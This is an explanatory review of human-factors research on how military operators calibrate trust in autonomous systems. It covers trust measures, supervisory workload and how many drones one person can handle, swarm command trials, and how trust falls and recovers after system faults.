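# How operators calibrate trust in autonomous military systems, and how system anomalies affect it

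## What does calibrated trust in an autonomous military system mean, and how is it measured?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a machine can do in the situation at hand. The concept grew out of research on cockpits, ships and factories, and armed forces now apply it to aircraft, sensors and weapons that fly, search or pick out targets with little direct control. The people who supervise these systems sometimes have only seconds to accept or stop an action. For example, software may label an approaching object as a missile and start a countdown to launch. The air defence operator cannot see the object and has no time to retrace how the software reached its label. A friendly crew may die if the label is wrong and the launch goes ahead, as in the Patriot missile incidents of 2003, but the attack gets through if the operator stops the launch when the label is right. The operator therefore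 has to judge whether to accept this label in these conditions. The US Department of Defense has founded a centre for measuring trust of this kind.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The operator of an autonomous system sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes, while the system acts by itself. Engineers call this role supervisory control, and military writers say the person is "on the loop". Automation is a machine doing a task that a person once did, such as a sensor sweeping the horizon in a fixed pattern. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without human direction, so a drone that picks its own route around a radar site has some autonomy. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites NASA's version of the distinction, in which automation runs through pre-planned instructions and an autonomous system pursues goals independently of outside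 control.

The more latitude a system has, the more often it may do something its operator did not foresee. An anomaly is any behaviour that departs from what the designers intended or what the operator expects. Examples include a sensor fault, a misclassified truck, and a correct manoeuvre that surprises the operator. The last kind matters because an operator can lose trust in a system that did nothing wrong.

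Military researchers still use the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review of work in psychology, sociology and engineering. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the operator's attitude that a system will help achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the system or acting on its output, whatever the operator's attitude. Other writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of taking it. Lee and See separated these meanings using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may believe that a classifier is usually right over water, feel comfortable leaving it to work, intend to accept its next label, and then accept it. Factors other than trust can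 intervene at each of these steps.

Lee and See also explained that operators can base their trust on a system's performance (its record of success), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust tends to be stable when it has several of these bases, but can collapse easily when it has only one. An operator who cannot follow how a classifier works must rely mostly on its record, which may come from conditions unlike the current ones.

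Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Overtrust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. The same level of trust can be warranted one day and too high the next, when fog has degraded the sensor. Hobbs and colleagues call the capability side of the match trustworthiness. They tie it to the authority people have granted a system and to the consequences of its actions, so a drone may be trustworthy enough to search an area but not to strike within it.

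Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) supplied the field's terms for the behaviour that follows from poor calibration. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they identified false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people left to supervise it. They warned that abuse can lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

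Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) describe the opposite error. US Army operators of the Shadow drone reject its highly reliable automatic landing and land it manually, which requires a long checklist and gives them more chances to make a mistake. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often make either error.

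Part of an operator's trust has little to do with the machine itself. In a 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir divided the sources of variation in trust into three layers, which Hobbs and colleagues adopt for space systems. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the setting and the operator's state of mind. Learned trust starts from the particular system's reputation and develops with experience of it. A drone operator's trust in a new target recogniser rests mostly on disposition and hearsay during the first shift, and mostly on experience after a month.

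People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 percent. They also cite a comparison in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Results from student volunteers may therefore be misleading about trained crews.

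### Why operators rely on systems they distrust, and the reverse

An operator who trusts an aid may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People who trust themselves more than the machine also tend to do the task themselves, even if they think well of the machine. Conversely, Hobbs and colleagues note that an overloaded operator is likely to rely on an automated assistant without trusting it. Similarly, military crew members who are ordered to treat a certain reading as hostile will accept it whatever they think of the sensor.

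How much operators say they trust automation may not predict how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, completed four five-minute trials on a computer simulation. They handled system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management, and could hand any of these tasks to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable, depending on the trial. Their general propensity to trust automation correlated with the trust they reported after each trial, but neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on.

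The type of task and the aviators' workload did predict use. Without a prompt, the aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When prompted to turn the automation on, they were more likely to agree if they had rated their workload as high. The difference between 70 and 90 percent reliability had no detectable effect on use. With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, and five minutes gave them little time to notice a 20-point difference in reliability. Still, these data do not support using a crew's trust ratings to predict what it will do.

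### A classifier at sea and in clutter

Trust has to be calibrated in each situation, not only on average. In an example with invented figures, a classifier labels radar contacts as hostile or harmless. It is right 90 percent of the time over open sea, but only 60 percent of the time in clutter, where coastline, fishing boats and waves confuse the returns. If a patrol meets equal numbers of contacts in the two settings, the classifier is right 75 percent of the time overall. An operator who expects 75 percent accuracy everywhere therefore trusts the classifier too little over open sea and too much in clutter.

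| Setting | Classifier is right | Operator expects | Error in the operator's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 90% | 75% | 15 points too low |
| Clutter | 60% | 75% | 15 points too high |
| Whole patrol | 75% | 75% | none |

The operator's expectation of 75 is right on average over the whole patrol, since it is the mean of 90 and 60, but it is wrong for every individual contact. The operator undertrusts the classifier by 15 points at sea and overtrusts it by 15 points in clutter.

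Expecting the machine to be right 75 percent of the time in both settings leads to different errors depending on how accurate the operator is without help. Suppose that an operator either accepts the machine's label or ignores it. One who would be right 80 percent of the time alone, in either setting, ignores every label and scores 80 percent. Knowing the machine's true accuracy in each setting, this operator would accept its labels at sea and ignore them in clutter, scoring 90 and 80 percent, or 85 percent overall. The loss comes entirely from disuse at sea. A weaker operator, right 70 percent of the time alone, accepts every label and scores 75 percent. Knowing the true figures, this operator would score 90 percent at sea and 70 percent in clutter, or 80 percent overall, so the loss comes from misuse in clutter. Each operator makes ten avoidable mistakes in every 200 contacts.

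The average also changes with the mix of contacts. If the next patrol stays near the coast and four contacts in five lie in clutter, the classifier's overall accuracy falls to 66 percent. The operator's estimate of 75 percent, which looked perfect the day before, is now nine points too high, even though the software has not changed.

Lee and See use the terms resolution and temporal specificity for what is lacking in the operator's trust in this example. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and here a 30-point range in capability corresponds to a single level of trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a change of setting. The operator's trust has no temporal specificity. Functional specificity, which the example doesn't cover, is how far trust distinguishes among a system's parts.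 For instance, an operator might trust a drone's navigation but doubt its target recognition.

An accuracy figure such as "right 60 percent of the time" is a simplification because it combines false alarms with misses, which are failures to report something that is there. If a classifier's errors are mostly fishing boats labeled hostile, operators need a different kind of caution than if the errors are mostly hostile boats labeled harmless, even at the same accuracy.

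### What questionnaires and ratings capture

To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know the operator's trust and the system's true capability in the same situation, on comparable scales. Experimenters know the capability in a simulator because they set it, but in the field often nobody knows it. Trust scores are also hard to compare with capability, because a score of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular accuracy. In many experiments, researchers therefore test whether trust rises when accuracy rises, which is easier. If it does, operators are sensitive to the system's quality, but they may still trust it far too much or too little.

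Questionnaires are the most common instrument. The Checklist for Trust between People and Automation (2000) has 12 items on trust and distrust, and Ranes and colleagues gave it to their aviators after each trial. Researchers measure dispositional trust before the task, with a six-item questionnaire on the propensity to trust automation. Another scale asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a system will behave in a given way, which comes closer to a figure that can be compared with its actual performance. Researchers can adapt questionnaires to almost any context at little cost. But they usually give them after a mission or between its parts, so each score covers a period in which trust may have risen and fallen several times. The operator in the example above would report 75 percent at the end of the patrol and appear perfectly calibrated.

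The Continuous Online Numerical Score attempts to close this gap by having participants rate their trust during the mission. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a single rating from 1 (no trust in the system's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). One key raises the rating by a point, another lowers it and a third confirms it. Participants could change their rating at any time, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each report. Because the latest rating stands until the participant changes it, the researchers could pair it with whatever the person did next.

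Twenty-eight adults rated their trust in a system that suggested flight paths for drones during a simulated civilian search and rescue after a tornado in Houston. Eleven had served in the military, but only five had experience as a drone pilot or sensor operator. They directed four or eight drones through 12-minute missions. Every three minutes, without the participants being told, the suggestions switched between good ones and poor ones that might lead outside the search area or through smoke. In the opening phase, ratings on a five-point scale averaged 2.98 when the suggestions were good and 2.66 when they were poor. The ratings had a statistically significant but modest association with how participants used the suggestions, and did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance. Participants also ignored the prompts to give a rating so often that researchers had to remind them aloud.

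*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used the same score in a more military setting. In an F-16 simulator, 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 novices directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. The aircraft pooled their sensor data into a confidence figure for each suspected radar, and the participant had to decide whether the radar was a real target or a decoy. Ratings averaged 3.82 in missions the researchers classed as good and 2.37 in those classed as bad, a far larger difference than in the rescue task.

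Several features of the study limit what that difference shows. Participants were told after each decision whether they had been right, and the averages give extra weight to ratings made soon after this feedback. A pilot in combat may wait hours for that information or never get it. The paper's design table is also inconsistent with its results section about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions, so it is unclear exactly what the averages compare. Both authors work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company that funded the study and helped to develop the score, so an independent replication would be useful.

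In the F-16 study, as in the rescue task, trust ratings did not correlate significantly with performance. The ratings could still be valid, because high trust helps when a system is right and hurts when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out in missions that mix good and bad recommendations. How closely trust matches the system's accuracy should predict performance, but the ratings measure only trust.

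### What behaviour and the body reveal

Researchers can infer trust from what operators do, without interrupting them. Hartzler and colleagues treated accepting a set of suggestions unread as a sign of high trust, opening and checking it as moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as very low trust. Participants checked 81 percent of the 841 sets, rejected 96 unread and accepted only 23 unread, leaving few examples of the behaviour meant to indicate high trust. The researchers suspected that people checked so much because the task left them time to do so. If they had been busier, they might have accepted more suggestions unread without trusting the system more.

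An observer cannot tell why an operator relied on a system from the behaviour alone. Participants in the F-16 study had a rule to treat any confidence figure above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack, so their agreement with the system reflects obedience to the rule as well as trust. Ranes and colleagues list other behavioural measures that suit aviation, though these may also reflect more than trust: how often an operator delegates a task, how often they override the automation, and how long they take to respond to an alert.

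When the experimenter knows whether the system was right, behaviour gives direct evidence of whether people rely on the system when they should, which no trust score can provide on its own. In the rescue task, participants who checked the suggestions accepted good ones significantly more often than poor ones. They also tended to reject poor ones more often, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because they had looked at the route first, however, their choices reflect judgement about a particular suggestion more than trust in its source.

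Gaze and physiological data could provide a continuous measure of trust without requiring anything of the operator. For example, a pilot who keeps glancing at what the automation is doing may doubt it. Scielzo and Lin cite a US military research programme on air combat that assessed trust from eye tracking and pilots' use of the controls. They also describe a preliminary 2024 model that classified trust from gaze patterns. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of their own trust in the rescue experiment, so it can at best reproduce those ratings, including any errors in them.

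Heart rate is even harder to interpret. Scielzo and Lin fitted participants with a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of its signal, and procedural mistakes left them with data from the pilots only. The pilots' heart rates differed slightly more from their individual baselines in the 30 seconds before and after a report on a decision than at other times. Learning whether they had just bombed a decoy might well have that effect regardless of how much they trusted the system. Ranes and colleagues left bodily measures out of their analysis, reasoning that these track arousal, and therefore stress more than trust.

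### Twenty-two drone operators and a 20-point difference

Most researchers who run experiments on trust assume they can raise or lower it by changing how reliable the system is. Wilson and colleagues tested that assumption at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 22 qualified operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones, who flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's training simulator. Their main job was to find a high-value target in an area crowded with civilians. A target identification aid also reported enemy armoured vehicles, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90 percent accurate with 10 percent false alarms for 11 operators, and 70 percent accurate with 30 percent false alarms for the other 11.

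Afterwards, neither of two standard trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. The researchers had planned for a large effect of about one standard deviation, but found one of less than 0.2 standard deviations. They concluded that the method did not work without modification.

The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the better aid agreed more that it analysed problems consistently, and that when uncertain they would believe the system over themselves. But these were two of many questions, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes a significant result easier to reach. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust was widest among the most tired operators, who had come to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours. However, that analysis split 22 people into six groups, with fewer than four in each on average.

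The small sample is one likely reason no difference appeared. The pandemic stopped recruitment short of the planned 34, and only large effects can be detected with groups of 11. Another likely reason is that operators could have missed the difference in accuracy while searching a crowd for someone else, since 90 percent accuracy means one false alarm in every ten alerts and 70 percent means three. Earlier laboratory studies that served as models used wider gaps, such as 87.5 against 56 percent. The operators could also check each reported vehicle themselves, so it mattered less to them whether the aid was right.

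The result is less of a failure as a finding about calibration. If two groups equally trust aids that differ by 20 points, at least one group has the wrong amount of trust. But the sample is too small to establish that trust was equal, and the questionnaires could not show which group was wrong because their scores do not translate into accuracy. The researchers also recorded how often each operator clicked on the aid's suggested targets, which would have directly checked reliance, but they published only the questionnaire answers.

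## How does rising autonomy change the workload of human supervisors?

An operator who flies one drone by hand spends most of the mission holding height and heading and correcting for wind, glancing at the camera picture in between. An autopilot takes over the steering, and a route planner takes over most of the navigation. Armed forces would like operators to use the time this frees to supervise more drones.

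An operator supervising several drones has to monitor them all, decide which one needs attention, remember what it was doing, work out what is wrong with it and sometimes take control. Steering is continuous and fairly predictable, but these tasks come in bursts, and two or three can arrive together.

*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team could have only one human supervisor, and the designers had planned for a fleet that needed very little human help. At the first event, however, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong object or location. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

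Even with a single vehicle, automating the steering may not make the driver's job easier, because the driver still has to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that automation left drivers with a poor level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

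### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew mainly on industrial process control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

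Monitoring is also hard in itself because vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period, declines quickly. Bainbridge, citing laboratory work by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

Many military tasks consist of this kind of watching. Patriot crews sat through long idle watches, and navy operators search sonar images of the seabed for possible threats. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* that these navy operators often inspect an entire set of images without finding a threat. People who expect few targets tend to stop searching too early, and lack of sleep makes the boredom worse, so a low workload can be as much of a problem as a high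 one.

Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what the vehicles are doing, what that implies for the mission and what the vehicles will probably do next. An operator who steers a drone picks up much of this knowledge while steering, but a supervisor has to gather it from displays, usually for several drones in turn. If one drone suddenly heads home, the supervisor must find out what its orders were, how much battery it has left and whether its neighbours are turning back too. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a drone supervisor may have only seconds to understand the situation.

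### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments to see whether these costs grow as machines do more. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

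Routine performance improved as automation increased. Workload also fell, though less consistently. But with more automated systems, people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For a drone operator, that is the step from software that marks probable armoured vehicles to software that recommends which one to strike.

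Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by the statistical significance of their results, so the analysis is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Individual experiments also don't fit the pattern neatly. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people working on a simulated control task benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When the machine failed, people who had been taken out of this part of the task recovered less well, which is consistent with the meta-analysis. However, automating the choice between options lowered their workload and improved their situation awareness, though it improved performance only slightly.

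Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. A drone team with a failing radio network and changing orders is closer to a complex system. The meta-analysis gives good reason to test how a crew recovers from a failure, but it cannot predict how long that crew will take.

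### How many vehicles can one operator handle?

Researchers estimate the number of vehicles that one person can supervise, known as fan-out, from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance drops noticeably. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) uses the term robot attention demand for the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up. This fraction is the interaction time divided by the sum of the interaction and neglect times. Dividing the operator's whole time by it gives the estimate:

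vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes on its own and then needs one minute of attention. It takes up 10 percent of the operator's time, and the formula allows 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 drones.

Now one of the ten drones develops a fault and needs three minutes of attention after every two minutes on its own. It takes up 3/5, or 60 percent, of the operator's time. The nine healthy drones still need 90 percent, for a total of 150 percent. The faulty drone leaves the operator with 40 percent, enough for four healthy ones, so the operator can now handle five drones instead of ten.

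Measured values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early work by Olsen and Wood, whose participants assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they expected this number to depend heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) tested simulated urban search and rescue and found a fan-out of 2.30 with a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 with one that could not. These figures imply that one robot took up about 43 percent of the participant's time with planning and 60 percent without.

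Today's robots may need much less help. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a civilian study of robots learning to handle objects, a robot needed 21 seconds of human help during 2,472 seconds of work on the easiest of four tasks and 42 seconds in 1,365 on the most demanding. Extrapolating from this single robot, the researchers calculated that ten would occupy one shared operator for 8.5 percent of the time on the easiest task and 30.8 percent on the most demanding. They warned that these averages do not rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits.

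The formula leaves out waiting, a serious omission, because it assumes that no drone needs help while the operator is busy with another. Suppose instead that the nine minutes and the one minute are averages, that the actual times follow exponential distributions, and that the operator helps drones in the order they call. Standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of about two minutes for each minute of attention, even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the time. With five drones, the average wait falls to about half a minute, but the operator is idle for just over half the mission. A two-minute wait may not matter when a drone is circling over a field, but it matters a great deal when the drone's software has just labelled an approaching aircraft as hostile.

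The operator also needs time to switch between drones. If it takes half a minute to recall what a drone was doing, each interaction lasts a minute and a half and the estimate drops from ten drones to seven. The formula also assumes that the operator notices which drone needs help and that drones run into trouble independently, but jamming or a network failure could affect all of them at once. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that no universal number is practical.

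### When the number of drones changes

Hunt and colleagues studied how an operator's workload changes when drones join or leave a mission. They ran two online experiments with 34 adults from the UK and the US, recruited through a website for paid volunteers. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and afterwards participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

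In the first experiment, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips, or stayed the same size. After a decrease, participants tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the swarm had stayed that size. After an increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed. In the second experiment, with 18 people and up to 24 drones, workload ratings followed a similar pattern when the swarm changed by four drones. With changes of eight or more, the pattern disappeared, but accuracy dropped after increases and rose after decreases.

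If these results carry over to real missions, an operator who loses two drones to a fault will not immediately feel the lighter workload, and a sudden handover of eight more will cause mistakes. But the effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues compared averages and standard errors without reporting significance tests. They also acknowledged that software can do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Session length might also matter, since people in *From One to Many* (2024) found a task harder when they interacted with more active robots, particularly in the longest sessions.

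### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, or OFFSET, put the question to a practical test at US Army urban training sites.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that aimed to have a single operator command more than 150 vehicles. Another team measured the workload of its operators, called swarm commanders. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded emphatically that one human can.

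The data come from 12 shifts during the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders, who had both helped develop the system, took turns. The commander viewed a model of the site through a virtual reality headset and ordered "tactics", such as surveying a building, for small wheeled robots and drones to carry out. Software usually chose the vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own path. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

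Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. The average was about 47. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 counted as overload (3.1 percent, though the paper gives 3.2), and none were low enough to count as underload. More than half of the overload estimates came from two shifts with the same commander, on 16 and 17 November.

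| Time | Vehicles | What the commander was doing | Estimated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | 91 physical vehicles in the plan | Finding out which drones were still blocked and why others were returning | 70, the highest of the exercise |
| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | 30 simulated vehicles after a restart | Issuing orders while the system kept failing | 65 on average, the longest overload |
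| 17 November, 13:10 to 13:18 | More than 100 simulated vehicles | Issuing orders while the system accepted them | Mostly below 60 |

The number of vehicles explains little of this pattern. The longest overload came when the mobile network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same commander directed more than three times as many, mostly without overload. Simulated vehicles are easier to manage because they cannot block each other or crash, but that was true in both periods, so the difference in overload came from the system faults.

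Other peaks had similar causes. On 16 November the team was performing for visitors, so the commander began clearing blocked vehicles manually instead of waiting for them to clear themselves. Of that shift's 127 overload estimates, 70 came in the first 35 minutes. The next day, drones began falling from the sky in strong wind while the commander had no position data and could not order them home. Both commanders also found it tiring to select vehicles individually, which they had to do whenever they could not rely on automatic allocation.

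The study shows that one person can command the swarm under favourable conditions. The commanders were experts on their own system, and colleagues swapped batteries, watched for safety and ran the network. Simulated vehicles made up part of the swarm on most shifts. Printed tags stood in for enemies and bombs, so the robots were very unlikely to misidentify a target. Adams and colleagues expected that a system with more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload.

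The workload figures are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of one person supervising one aircraft, even though one commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed on every shift, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The commanders' own ratings, collected about every ten minutes, averaged only 33 on the same scale. On 17 November, a distraction prevented the collection of the one rating due at a moment of high estimated workload.

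### Does a busy operator rely on the machine regardless of trust?

A study of Army aviators by Ranes and colleagues partly supports the claim by Hobbs and colleagues that overload leads operators to rely on systems without trusting them. However, the evidence is only a correlation with the aviators' own workload ratings. An experimenter would need to raise workload and trust separately to find out whether workload increases reliance at every level of trust.

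The OFFSET commanders sometimes relied on software they distrusted and sometimes did not. When position data arrived half a minute late or more, they kept sending orders through a system that they knew had the wrong vehicle locations. "We were flying blind," one of them said. But the same commander felt "red lined" on a shift when the software might have launched real drones along with simulated ones, endangering colleagues in the launch area. The commander picked out the simulated drones one by one instead of letting the software choose. In this case, distrust reduced reliance and increased the workload. The claim that busy operators rely on automation regardless of trust is therefore too strong, at least when they can see that a mistake might hurt someone.

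Smith and colleagues tested whether tired operators rely more on an aid. They analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel trained in undersea threat detection, who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets and the participants accepted or rejected each cue. The software raised false alarms and missed targets at constant rates, which the researchers kept secret.

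Trust fell from 3.40 on a seven-point scale when participants were alert to 2.91 the next morning, but their use of the cues did not clearly change:

| Session | Trust (1 to 7) | False cues accepted | Correct cues rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (07:00 or 18:00) | 3.40 | 27% | 22% |
| 00:30 | 3.20 | 21% | 17% |
| 07:00 the next day | 2.91 | 23% | 19% |

Participants found about 80 percent of the main targets throughout. This steady performance cannot be attributed to the aid, because they did equally well without it when alert and never worked without it when tired. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, performance also held up overnight without the aid. Fatigue did affect how participants judged their own work, since they had become more confident in their false alarms by the last session.

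The results support the view that trust can change without changing reliance. They show no sign that tired operators rely more on automation, but fatigue is not the same as workload. Participants had up to three hours for each session and finished faster as the night went on, with the average time falling from 103 minutes when they were alert to 73 minutes the next morning. The last session was also their third with the aid, so the aid's repeated errors, as well as the lack of sleep, may have lowered their trust.

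## How does trust change when a system behaves abnormally?

The overnight sonar experiment could not show how much of the drop in trust came from the software's errors and how much from fatigue. Other researchers ask people to rate their trust after every trial, so they can relate each change to what the system just did. Most of these researchers use civilian tasks and recruit students or online volunteers.

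### How much should one failure matter?

Suppose a classifier has labelled nine of ten contacts correctly, so its operator expects it to be right 90 percent of the time. Another correct label would raise its record by about one point, to 10 out of 11 (91 percent), but an error would lower it by about eight points, to 9 out of 11 (82 percent). After that error, the classifier would need nine correct labels in a row to get back to 90 percent.

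A failure changes this operator's estimate more than a success does because the operator already expected a success, not because of a bias against the machine. If the classifier had been right five times out of ten, a success would raise the estimate by 4.5 points and a failure would lower it by the same amount. A steep drop in trust after a failure therefore doesn't prove that the operator overreacted, especially if the system had worked well until then.

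Operators have good reason to react more strongly to a failure in a new system than in one they have used for months, because one error changes a long record very little. If a system has labeled 90 of 100 contacts correctly, one more wrong label lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changes from trial to trial. Their participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. They could operate the pumps and the heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they tried to process as much juice as possible while keeping it at the right temperature. A pump failed in a single trial on one day and in every trial on another. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale.

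Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, reproduce the equation that Lee and Moray used to describe the ratings:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here, t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. The number φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ are the effects of the plant's performance and of a fault in the current trial, φ₂ and φ₃ scale those effects for the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation. Because faults have their own term, a fault can lower trust even when the participant keeps production up.

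The carry-over gives trust inertia. An example with invented figures shows how this works. If 60 percent of any loss of trust carries over to the next trial and each trial with a fault costs two points, trust falls below its usual level by the following amounts (leaving out the other terms in the equation):

| Trial | Fault in trial 1 only | Fault in trials 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
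| 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A persistent fault keeps lowering trust, but by less each time, and trust then takes several fault-free trials to recover. Lee and Moray saw the same general pattern in their participants, whose trust fell and recovered gradually.

In the example, the first good trial after the long fault restores 1.8 points, nearly as much as the first bad trial took away. The two changes are similar because the equation is linear, so removing a fault has the opposite effect of adding one, whatever the fitted coefficients are. The model describes inertia well, but it cannot be used to determine whether trust falls faster than it recovers.

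The ratings may also follow the plant's output too closely. The instructions told participants to assess the plant by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording led people to base their trust on performance and disregard outside causes. Nobody explained the pump failures to them, so they had little information besides the plant's performance.

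Dekarske and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside a software searcher. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, after which the software reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the odd circles it had found. For people whose searchers changed in capability from trial to trial, a model that included earlier trials described trust better than one based only on the current searcher. When the researchers tested their models on the other group, the improvement in predicting the next trust rating was moderate.

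### Does trust fall faster than it grows?

A single failure may well lower trust more than a single success raises it, as in the ten-contact record, but trust can still grow over a mission if failures are rare. For example, if an operator's trust rises one point after each success and falls five after each failure, it is four points higher after nine successes and one failure.

Rittenberg and colleagues gradually changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials, raising it from 50 to 100 percent for one group and lowering it from 100 to 50 percent for the other. Trust declined in both groups. The decline in the group whose aid improved looks like strong support for the common claim, but it may also reflect boredom over 300 trials or disappointment among people who expected a perfect machine.

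Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used a similar design but found no detectable change in trust in either group, although participants rated their trust every ten trials. The 80 online participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, when the true split was 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer.

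Participants' reliance on the aid changed with its reliability, although their trust did not visibly change. When they disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant alone.

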